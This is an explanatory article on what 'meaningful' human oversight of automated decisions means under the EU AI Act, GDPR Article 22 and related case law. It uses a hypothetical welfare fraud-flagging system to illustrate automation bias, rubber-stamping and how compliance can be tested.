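# Meaningful human oversight in AI regulation: what it guards against and whether it reflects distrust of automation

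## What is human oversight of AI, and why do laws ask for it to be "meaningful"?

Human oversight of AI is supervision by people who can monitor a system, interpret its output and intervene. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, the categories of AI that carry the Act's strictest duties. Data protection law in the EU and the UK also treats a decision differently depending on whether a person took a real part in it. Regulators often say that the person's part must be "meaningful", because an organisation could otherwise meet the requirement by having someone sit at a screen and press a button.

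In a hypothetical welfare agency, software compares every benefit claim with tax and payroll records and flags some as likely fraud. A caseworker must confirm or reject each flag, and the agency stops the payment and opens an investigation only if she confirms it. The software flags a man whose declared income is lower than the income on record. He may be lying, or his former employer may have kept reporting wages after he lost his job. The caseworker can't tell which from the records alone, but she might find out by calling the employer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the same kind of mismatch as an example of a claim that an automated welfare system should hand to a person.

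### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission named three approaches to oversight in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

A person in the loop approves each decision. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects the suggestion before anything happens. The caseworker is in the loop. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in. The caseworker would be on the loop if they watched a dashboard and the software stopped payments every night unless they cancelled the order first. A person in command decides whether and how to use the system, or, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) puts it, determines its high-level functioning. At the agency, this would be the director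 who bought the software, chose which benefits it covers and can switch it off.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not very informative by themselves. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop works as a gate, because no decision is made without them, while a person on the loop works as a switch, because the decision goes through unless they stop it. An influential scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts these one step apart: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels. If the caseworker is off sick, for example, the flagged man keeps receiving his money at level 5 but loses it at level 6.

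The answer also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The caseworker's role is mixed too. Flagged claims wait for her decision, but nobody looks at the claims the software leaves unflagged, so she can't catch the fraud it misses. If she also reviews the month's results and can have the flagging threshold changed, she influences future decisions but not past ones. Baum and Laux count that as a delayed form of being on the loop, and it comes close to what others call being in command.

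They go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, because someone whose click the process needs in order to run is part of that process, and supervising it is a different job. One person can do both jobs, but the two roles may then conflict. This usage is tidy but seems narrower than the law's. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the published text of the AI Act's oversight article, singles out systems that supply "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which is the caseworker's situation. In the wider usage, an overseer is anyone whose job is to supervise a system or review its output, which includes the caseworker.

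### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a caseworker who has seen the words "likely fraud" hears guilt in a man's nervous voice on the phone. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's, as when a caseworker remembers one embarrassing false flag and now dismisses sound ones. Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without examining it.

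Automation bias can lead to rubber-stamping, but the two are easily confused and need different remedies. People may rubber-stamp for reasons unrelated to trust in the software. The caseworker may have three hundred flags to review in one afternoon, in which case training against automation bias would do little to help. Her manager may want a written justification for every rejection and none for a confirmation. The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Conversely, someone can read every file attentively and still rely too heavily on the flag.

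Rubber-stamping is also hard to detect from outside. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags are correct. A caseworker who confirms all 100 without reading them will make the same decision as a careful and accurate colleague in 90 cases, and will wrongly confirm the flags on the other ten claimants. An auditor who only counts confirmations, without reopening the files, cannot tell whether the caseworker was careless or had a batch in which every flag was correct. The EDPS considers a decision effectively automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The scholar Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation".

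### Where the word "meaningful" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". A month later Article 36, a British NGO that campaigns to limit the harm from weapons, pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a promise of "human control" by itself rules out almost nothing, because nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a human setting some parameters of its mission. The paper also quoted a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

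Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named some minimum requirements:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons why the system proposed a given target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

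That November, Article 36 took the matter to the UN. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked when human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of the UN talks on such weapons, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people began leaving off the last three words. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that this left it unclear whether the human had to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. This matters because Article 36 had held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. The welfare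 agency could have the same problem. A caseworker who confirms five hundred flags with one click has some control over the batch, but it is hard to say that she controls the decision about the man with the odd payroll record.

Article 36 (2016) explained the reasoning behind the phrase "meaningful human control" in a background paper for a UN meeting of experts. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Human control must therefore pass some threshold, which the paper calls "meaningful". Article 36 acknowledged that the word mainly indicates that the necessary form of control still has to be defined. Liu and Xu count the United States among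 the critics who find the phrase too subjective and ambiguous to apply. Article 36 answered that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "effective" would be just as vague until someone spelled out the elements of control. Liu and Xu report that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

A similar worry came up in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement does not take a decision outside this rule, although on a literal reading a single keystroke by an employee would. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since put the word "meaningful" into statute, defining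 a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whether or not the data protection authorities had the weapons debate in mind, their concern is essentially Article 36's second premise, applied to decisions about things like benefit payments and loans.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes how discussion of human oversight, long centred on autonomous weapons, widened to general AI regulation as EU lawmakers set out to require human involvement in high-risk AI, including non-lethal systems.

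### "Meaningful" and "effective"

The EU's AI Act uses "effectively" rather than "meaningfully". Article 14 requires providers, the bodies that develop AI systems and place them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In 2016 the advocacy group Article 36 had considered "effective" but preferred "meaningful", partly because "effective" is about outcomes while "meaningful" derives from a principle. This suggests using "meaningful" to describe whether a person had the information, authority and time to judge, and did judge, and "effective" to describe the result.

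Real involvement and effectiveness can each occur without the other. Imagine that the caseworker reads every file closely and is free to reject any flag, but the only evidence in the files comes from the same faulty payroll records that misled the software. She is really involved, but she catches no errors. Now imagine that the agency tells her to reject every flag based on payroll data more than sixty days old. She applies the rule without thinking about any claimant, and wrongful stoppages fall by half. Her oversight is fairly effective, but it is doubtful whether she exercised any judgement.

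Regulators distinguish "meaningful" from "effective" oversight less sharply than this. The EDPS defines both terms for the purposes of its own paper, not as a legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" if it is active involvement, more than a formality, that improves the quality of the system's decisions. It calls oversight "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Better decisions are themselves an outcome, so the first definition includes much of the second, and the caseworker with the faulty records would meet neither definition.

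Neither law fully defines its key term. Article 14 lists things that overseers must be able to do but does not define "effectively". The British Act requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider one factor, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics), and lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on the new British rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation in March 2026. Some of the vagueness may be unavoidable. Baum and Laux define an overseer partly by the capacity to reduce risks "substantially", but concede that it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough when there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

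### Two explanations of the requirement

Lawmakers may require human oversight because they distrust automation and do not want to leave decisions about people's income, health or liberty to a machine without a person to check it. If this explanation is right, the demand for oversight should weaken as systems become more accurate, unless lawmakers object to machines making such decisions at all, however well they make them.

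The other explanation is that people and machines need to interact before anyone can trust AI for good reasons. After following up several hundred flags, the caseworker might learn that the software is very good at spotting duplicate claims but poor at assessing people who have just lost a job. Her trust would then be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is for a given task. Claimants will never examine the software themselves, but they might have better grounds for trusting the agency if they know that someone like her checks the flags and can overturn them. On this account, oversight is useful even when the software is excellent, because somebody has to find that out. The two explanations also differ on the value of carefully checking a flag that turns out to be correct. The check changes nothing if the caseworker is there only to stop the software's mistakes, but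 it is as informative as finding a wrong flag if she is there to learn when to rely on the software.

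## What must an overseer be able to do under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to do so. In the welfare example, the provider is the firm that sells the fraud-flagging software and the deployer is the agency. The caseworker is the overseer, but neither article places a duty on her.

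### Which systems need an overseer

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo outside assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, border control and access to essential public benefits.

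The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system only by its intended purpose, which human involvement does not change, so the agency's software does not escape the rules because a caseworker makes the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the agency's case, software flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud, and a case handler then assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes this software as high-risk because the flag already exposes the claim to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

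Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, prepare an assessment or improve work that a person has already finished, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people. How people work with a system can help to show that its task is that limited, but a provider can't get the exemption just by requiring human involvement. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, sums up the Commission's position as "no human-in-the-loop exemption".

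Some of the exemptions do seem to depend on a person's diligence, though. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A case handler who trusts the summaries may stop checking the reports. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, had already criticised Article 6(3) because people can rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them. Article 14 imposes no duty to guard against this when a system is exempt, and the provider decides on the exemption without prior review by an authority. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias when assessing whether a system is exempt.

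The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would presumably cover Article 14 itself.

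### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from normal use. For example, if the agency began using fraud scores to decide whose claim to process first, that might count as misuse the provider should have foreseen.

The article puts particular weight on risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the Act, the caseworker's main job is therefore to deal with the risks that remain, and she is not expected to make up for badly prepared data or an inaccurate model.

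Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of the fraud software might build in a screen that shows which payroll record triggered a flag. It might also specify that caseworkers should phone the employer before confirming a flag based on old records, which only the agency can arrange. The provider identifies both kinds of measure, although it may know very little about how the agency's offices work.

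### The five abilities

Under paragraph 4 of Article 14, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- They can understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. The caseworker would need to know that the software does badly with people who have just lost a job, and be able to notice if the number of flags suddenly doubled.
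- They can remain aware of their possible tendency towards automation bias.
- They can interpret the output correctly. "Likely fraud" could mean a 90% probability of fraud, or only that the claim is among the most suspicious 5%, and a sensible caseworker would treat the two very differently.
- They can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
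- They can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stop button makes more sense for a factory robot than for software in a benefits office. If someone halts the fraud software halfway through its nightly run, it is not obvious whether the safe state is to release the flagged payments or to hold them. Stopping a system can also do more harm than letting it run. The European Parliament proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks, but the adopted text has no such exception.

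Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, but it does not require them to do any of these things. A caseworker may have a clear screen, good instructions and a working override button, and still confirm every flag without reading it. The best argument that this would breach the Act rests on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, because confirming flags without reading them is hardly effective oversight.

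### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 does require an actual check for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under paragraph 5, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

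The requirement to verify the match separately is important because a second reviewer who can see that the first has confirmed it may defer to both her colleague and the machine. The second check then adds little.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers a check by two people disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the strictest oversight rule in the Act may not apply where people most need it.

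### What the deployer must add

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the agency, as the deployer, to use the software according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Authority and support are probably the easiest of these to neglect. If the caseworker needs her manager's signature for every rejection, she has an override button but little authority to use it. The Act sets no numerical standard for any of the four conditions, such as a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities.

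Article 4 of the Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty on the grounds that it was a burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Article 26 is therefore a firmer basis than Article 4 for insisting on trained overseers.

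### The clause on automation bias

The second of the five abilities is to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the system. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do this, but the clause does not directly require anyone to be aware of the tendency or to rely less on the system. A comparable law on tired drivers would require carmakers to help drivers remember that they may get tired, but would not limit driving hours.

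Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. Experiments had documented the bias in fields such as aviation and medicine long before, and Parliament referred to such experiments in an opinion that preceded the Act. The clause was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021. But Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers singled out this bias, and the final Act's recitals do not explain it either.

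The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite error to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this could give providers a reason to push overseers towards rejecting too much, for example by attaching a note of doubt to the system's outputs. The provider would look compliant, while the deployer would pay for the unnecessary corrections and some of the people affected would lose out on correct decisions. In the welfare case, the agency would pay out on fraudulent claims that the software had rightly flagged. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the one-sided wording may amount to a choice in favour of human autonomy, with the law tolerating people's own mistakes more readily than mistakes they make by deferring to a machine. That would fit the view that the requirement comes from distrust of automation, since a law written purely to produce calibrated trust would presumably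 have named both errors.

Their other main criticism is that the clause binds the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones. Psychologists have linked automation bias to many things:

| Possible cause of automation bias | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| Design of the interface and how it presents information | Provider |
| Content of the instructions | Provider |
| Training | Both |
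| Workload and complexity of the task | Deployer |
| Whether overseers answer for the outcome | Deployer |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | Deployer, in part, through shifts and selection |

The provider can put a warning on the caseworker's screen, but it can't stop the agency from giving her three hundred flags to review in an afternoon. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act focuses on providers because it builds on European product safety law, which deals mainly with the makers of products. They argue that Article 26 can fill part of the gap. If lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "competence, training and authority" that deployers must look for in overseers should include awareness of it. They present this as a plausible reading, and Article 26 does not mention the bias.

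### Why the clause is hard to enforce

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine, but a regulator would first have to establish the breach, which may be hard because awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the defence that a provider only has to enable awareness and can do so with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, it matters whether the warning worked, and the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that it did not.

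This makes the provider's duty more substantial but leaves the regulator with the harder question of how to show that automation bias occurred. Suppose the caseworker confirmed the flag on the man with the odd payroll record, and he turned out to be innocent. She may have deferred to the software, or she may have read the file carefully and drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false record. A single decision rarely shows which happened, and a legal case often concerns only one or a few decisions. Someone could re-enact the oversight process as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would usually cost too much. Standardised tests might one day make it cheaper, although Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how much a comparable test for unconscious social bias can predict.

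They therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If the logs showed that the caseworker confirmed flags every six seconds, an expert could say with some confidence that she was not reading the files. It would be harder to say why, because automation bias and an impossible workload are both possible explanations, and each would suggest that a different party was responsible.

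Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer to measure a decision against. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. The provider of a recruitment system states that its outputs are fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's own test. The overseer may still judge it fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. She is not bound by the provider's statistic, because her task under Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. If she lets the list stand, an expert would struggle to tell whether she deferred to the machine or made a defensible judgement.

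### Checklists and performance tests

Langer and colleagues ask how anyone could test compliance with Article 14 before something goes wrong. They describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor could turn the article into a checklist. The auditor would check whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to overtrust the system, whether they have had adequate training on its limitations, and whether there is a stop button. This method is inexpensive and familiar from other kinds of audit, but an agency could satisfy every item while its caseworkers caught no errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items on the overseers' skills or on how long they may work without a break.

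The alternative is to measure what overseers do. Langer and colleagues envision studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, to see which helps overseers most.

The agency could run such a test by slipping ten flags it knows to be wrong into a batch of a hundred. Suppose the caseworker rejects four of the ten wrong flags and nine of the ninety correct ones. The agency needs both figures, because rejecting all hundred flags would catch every error but also dismiss ninety correct flags. The six wrong flags she confirmed would not by themselves show automation bias, since the files may have been hard. To check, the agency could give the same files without the flags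 to a similar group of caseworkers. If they cleared nine of the ten wrongly flagged claimants, the flags probably misled her.

The agency learns far more from this than it would from a checklist, but it needs people who can design and interpret experiments, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. That seems sensible, but a checklist can also give a clear but wrong result, so it may not reliably show when an experiment is necessary.

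Neither method sets a threshold for effective oversight, and Article 14 doesn't indicate whether, for example, catching four errors in ten is enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without a threshold, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify after the event whatever they had done. Honest firms, especially small ones, may also hold back from using AI because they can't tell whether they comply.

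### The draft European standard

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal as a "harmonised" standard, regulators must presume that a system that conforms to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

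The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In December 2025 AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, was still referring organisations to a draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency, and oversight has since received a part of its own. The German standards institute published the new draft on 7 August 2026 as part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The published contents list consists only of headings, but these follow Article 14 closely and in places go beyond it:

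- Three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.
- The time available to react, cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload.
- Measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with limits on the risk that may remain.
- Separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state.
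- Biometric identification, including technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed matches, and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.
- Awareness of automation bias, followed by a separate clause on testing for it.

The last heading is the most interesting because the text of the Act requires only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier had predicted that standards bodies would be reluctant to prescribe tests in every case. They proposed instead that the standards should at least refer to current research on how people interact with AI, so that the duty would develop with the evidence, and that this should bind deployers as well as providers. The draft may fall short on the second point. The scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same document, describes it as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market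 or put them into service.

The public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October 2026, and the document is still a draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that month, reports that by late October only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published, on quality management, and that CEN and CENELEC were still developing the rest. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A parallel international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

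### When the duties begin

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the standards, and the European Union gave this delay as one of its reasons for amending the Act in July 2026. The amendment moved the start of the oversight duties for systems on the Annex III list, including the fraud software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as safety components, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

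Older systems may have longer to comply. The Act generally covers systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change, according to the European Commission. If the welfare agency bought its software early enough and the design doesn't change significantly, Articles 14 and 26 may not protect the man with the odd payroll record until then.

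## When is a person's part in a decision enough to stop it counting as automated?

Employing a caseworker doesn't release the welfare agency from any of its duties under the AI Act, but it can release the agency from some duties under data protection law. The GDPR's special protections for solely automated decisions do not apply if the caseworker takes a real part in stopping a payment.

### What the threshold decides

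Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so an organisation may not make such decisions even if nobody objects.

A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a note on a ruling discussed below. The GDPR's article on access to data also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (quoted in CIPL, 2024, from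 an industry-backed think tank).

Stopping a benefit has legal effects. The agency has no contract with the claimant, and the consent of someone who needs the money to pay rent is hardly free. So the agency would probably need a law authorising the software to stop payments by itself, but it doesn't need one if a caseworker takes a meaningful part in the decision.

A person can therefore review the case either before or after the payment stops. If the caseworker examines the file beforehand, the decision is not solely automated. Alternatively, the law may allow the software to stop the payment, and the man with the odd payroll record can then ask for a person to look at it. He would probably prefer the earlier review, since otherwise he has no income while he waits.

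### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

Suppose the software produces 2,000 flags a month. If caseworkers spend twenty minutes on each, reading the file and sometimes phoning an employer, the agency needs about 670 hours a month, or more than four full-time staff. At fifteen seconds per flag, it needs a little over eight hours. In both cases, a person looks at each flag before the agency acts on it. If the agency can pass off the fifteen-second check as human involvement, it avoids the restrictions on automated decisions and keeps nearly all the savings of automation.

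Organisations can also describe the software's role as minor. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) discusses a tool that Britain's Home Office used to sort visa applications. Facing a legal challenge, the Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It promised a review and stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. No judge therefore ruled on whether sorting the applications had in effect decided some of them. The full details of the algorithm are still unknown.

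The incentive to stay outside Article 22 can also encourage organisations to give their reviewers time and authority, provided they expect someone to check. Without such checks, the threshold mostly rewards organisations for appearing to involve people.

### The regulators' test

The EU's data protection authorities warn in joint guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this warning in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

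The last condition is demanding because, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out, the relevant data can include more than the algorithm processed, such as something the affected person adds. If reviewers have no room to judge whether they need other information, the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, a caseworker might read every file closely but see only the same misleading payroll records the software used. If the agency forbids her to phone the employer, her close reading may not be enough to stop the decision counting as automated.

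*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), similarly recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Independence is the most useful addition, because a reviewer with full formal powers can still feel pressure to give the answer the employer wants. According to *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the authority asks whether reviewers are under pressure to dispute the automated decision or to leave it unquestioned, and whether they get the information they need in time to use it.

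### When a score is already the decision

All these tests concern the person who makes the final decision. But the important step may have come earlier, in another organisation.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculates scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

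The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating such a score could itself be a solely automated decision under Article 22. Before the ruling, GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR's 'Automated Decision-Making' Rules* suggested the case could undermine credit rating as a business model.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

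The main argument for this reading was that the alternative would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the score but would not have to explain it to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, because it did not know how the score was calculated. The two firms could avoid explaining any refusal by dividing the work this way and having a person sign each one.

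The ruling did not ban credit scoring. The exceptions in Article 22 still apply. The Court expressed serious doubts about whether German law validly authorised the practice, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

Deciding when someone draws "strongly" on a score is harder. Suppose a loan officer refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores. As with the caseworker's confirmations, the count alone can't show whether she read the files, and a test based on it would be most likely to flag the most accurate scores. A better test would be to change only the score in each file. If officers who saw a good score on the same files approved most of the loans, the score determined the outcome. Article 22 doesn't require such a test, so a court will usually have to infer the score's influence from the bank's records and procedures.

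Unlike the bank, the welfare agency runs the software itself. Nobody can send the claimant back and forth between two firms, so the argument about a gap is weaker. The question is more likely to be the usual one of whether the caseworker's review was a token gesture.

### Uber's reviewers

Dutch courts have applied that ordinary test to drivers whom Uber removed from its app for alleged fraud, and disagreed about whether Uber's reviewers made a difference to those decisions.

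Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, and a team of employees in Kraków reviewed the cases. Uber said that two members of the team had to agree before it deactivated a driver's account. In March 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement, so Article 22 did not apply.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that the human intervention had been little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber's employees worked far from the drivers, who had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts. The court treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about them.

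The two courts seem to have looked at different things. Requiring two employees to agree is, on paper, a stricter procedure than most. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had led someone to examine the particular driver's case, which makes it harder to pass the threshold just by adding staff.

It also suggests that the organisation should keep records, since a driver can't know what happened in an office in Kraków. If the welfare agency claims that its caseworker took a meaningful part, it would be wise to record what she looked at, whom she called and why she agreed with the flag, because a log with only her name and the time would prove little.

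### The Dutch authority's guidance

The guidelines' conditions are brief, so Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to turn them into practical advice. It published a consultation draft in March 2025, took comments until 6 April and planned to publish a revised version later that year. The draft is a set of questions, grouped under people, technology, process and governance, for those who design and carry out reviews. The authority stresses that it is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process.

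Many of its examples involve a reviewer who is present and willing but can't do much:

| Example in the Dutch draft | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| An algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the worker had a dentist's appointment | Facts that the algorithm does not have |
| A manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change the record | A practical way to correct the error |
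| A firm handling insurance claims instructs its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often | Freedom from the employer's financial interest |
| An interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership, but an algorithm has scored the candidate 9 on the basis of a cover letter | Permission to rely on judgement that is hard to put into numbers |

People's judgements are often harder to explain than a score appears to be, so requiring a precise reason for every override will tend to favour the machine. But a reviewer who never has to give reasons can act on prejudice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that people have biases an algorithm may lack, and that removing those biases can be a reason to use one. It doesn't say how much weight an unexplained judgement should have.

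The timing of the review also matters. A school might use an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" and then ask a teacher to check the label, or it might use one that presents several pieces of information from which the teacher draws a conclusion. In the authority's view, the decision in the first case has essentially already been made, although a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. The welfare software works like the first case, since the caseworker starts from the words "likely fraud".

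The draft criticises how such labels look on a screen. A red risk score can imply that someone has committed fraud when they have not, and a score such as 0.5 means little without an explanation of its basis and how it compares with other scores. An interface that offers only "yes" and "no" may also remove options the reviewer used to have. Before the software, the caseworker might have kept paying the man while she asked for a letter from his former employer. If she can now only confirm or reject the flag, she has less discretion, even though she makes every final decision.

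Some of the suggestions would keep reviewers from settling into a routine. The agency could:

- ask the caseworker to decide some cases before she sees the software's output, and then compare the results
- give her some cases that the software never saw
- mix randomly chosen claims in with the flagged ones, so that she can't assume that every file on her desk is suspicious.

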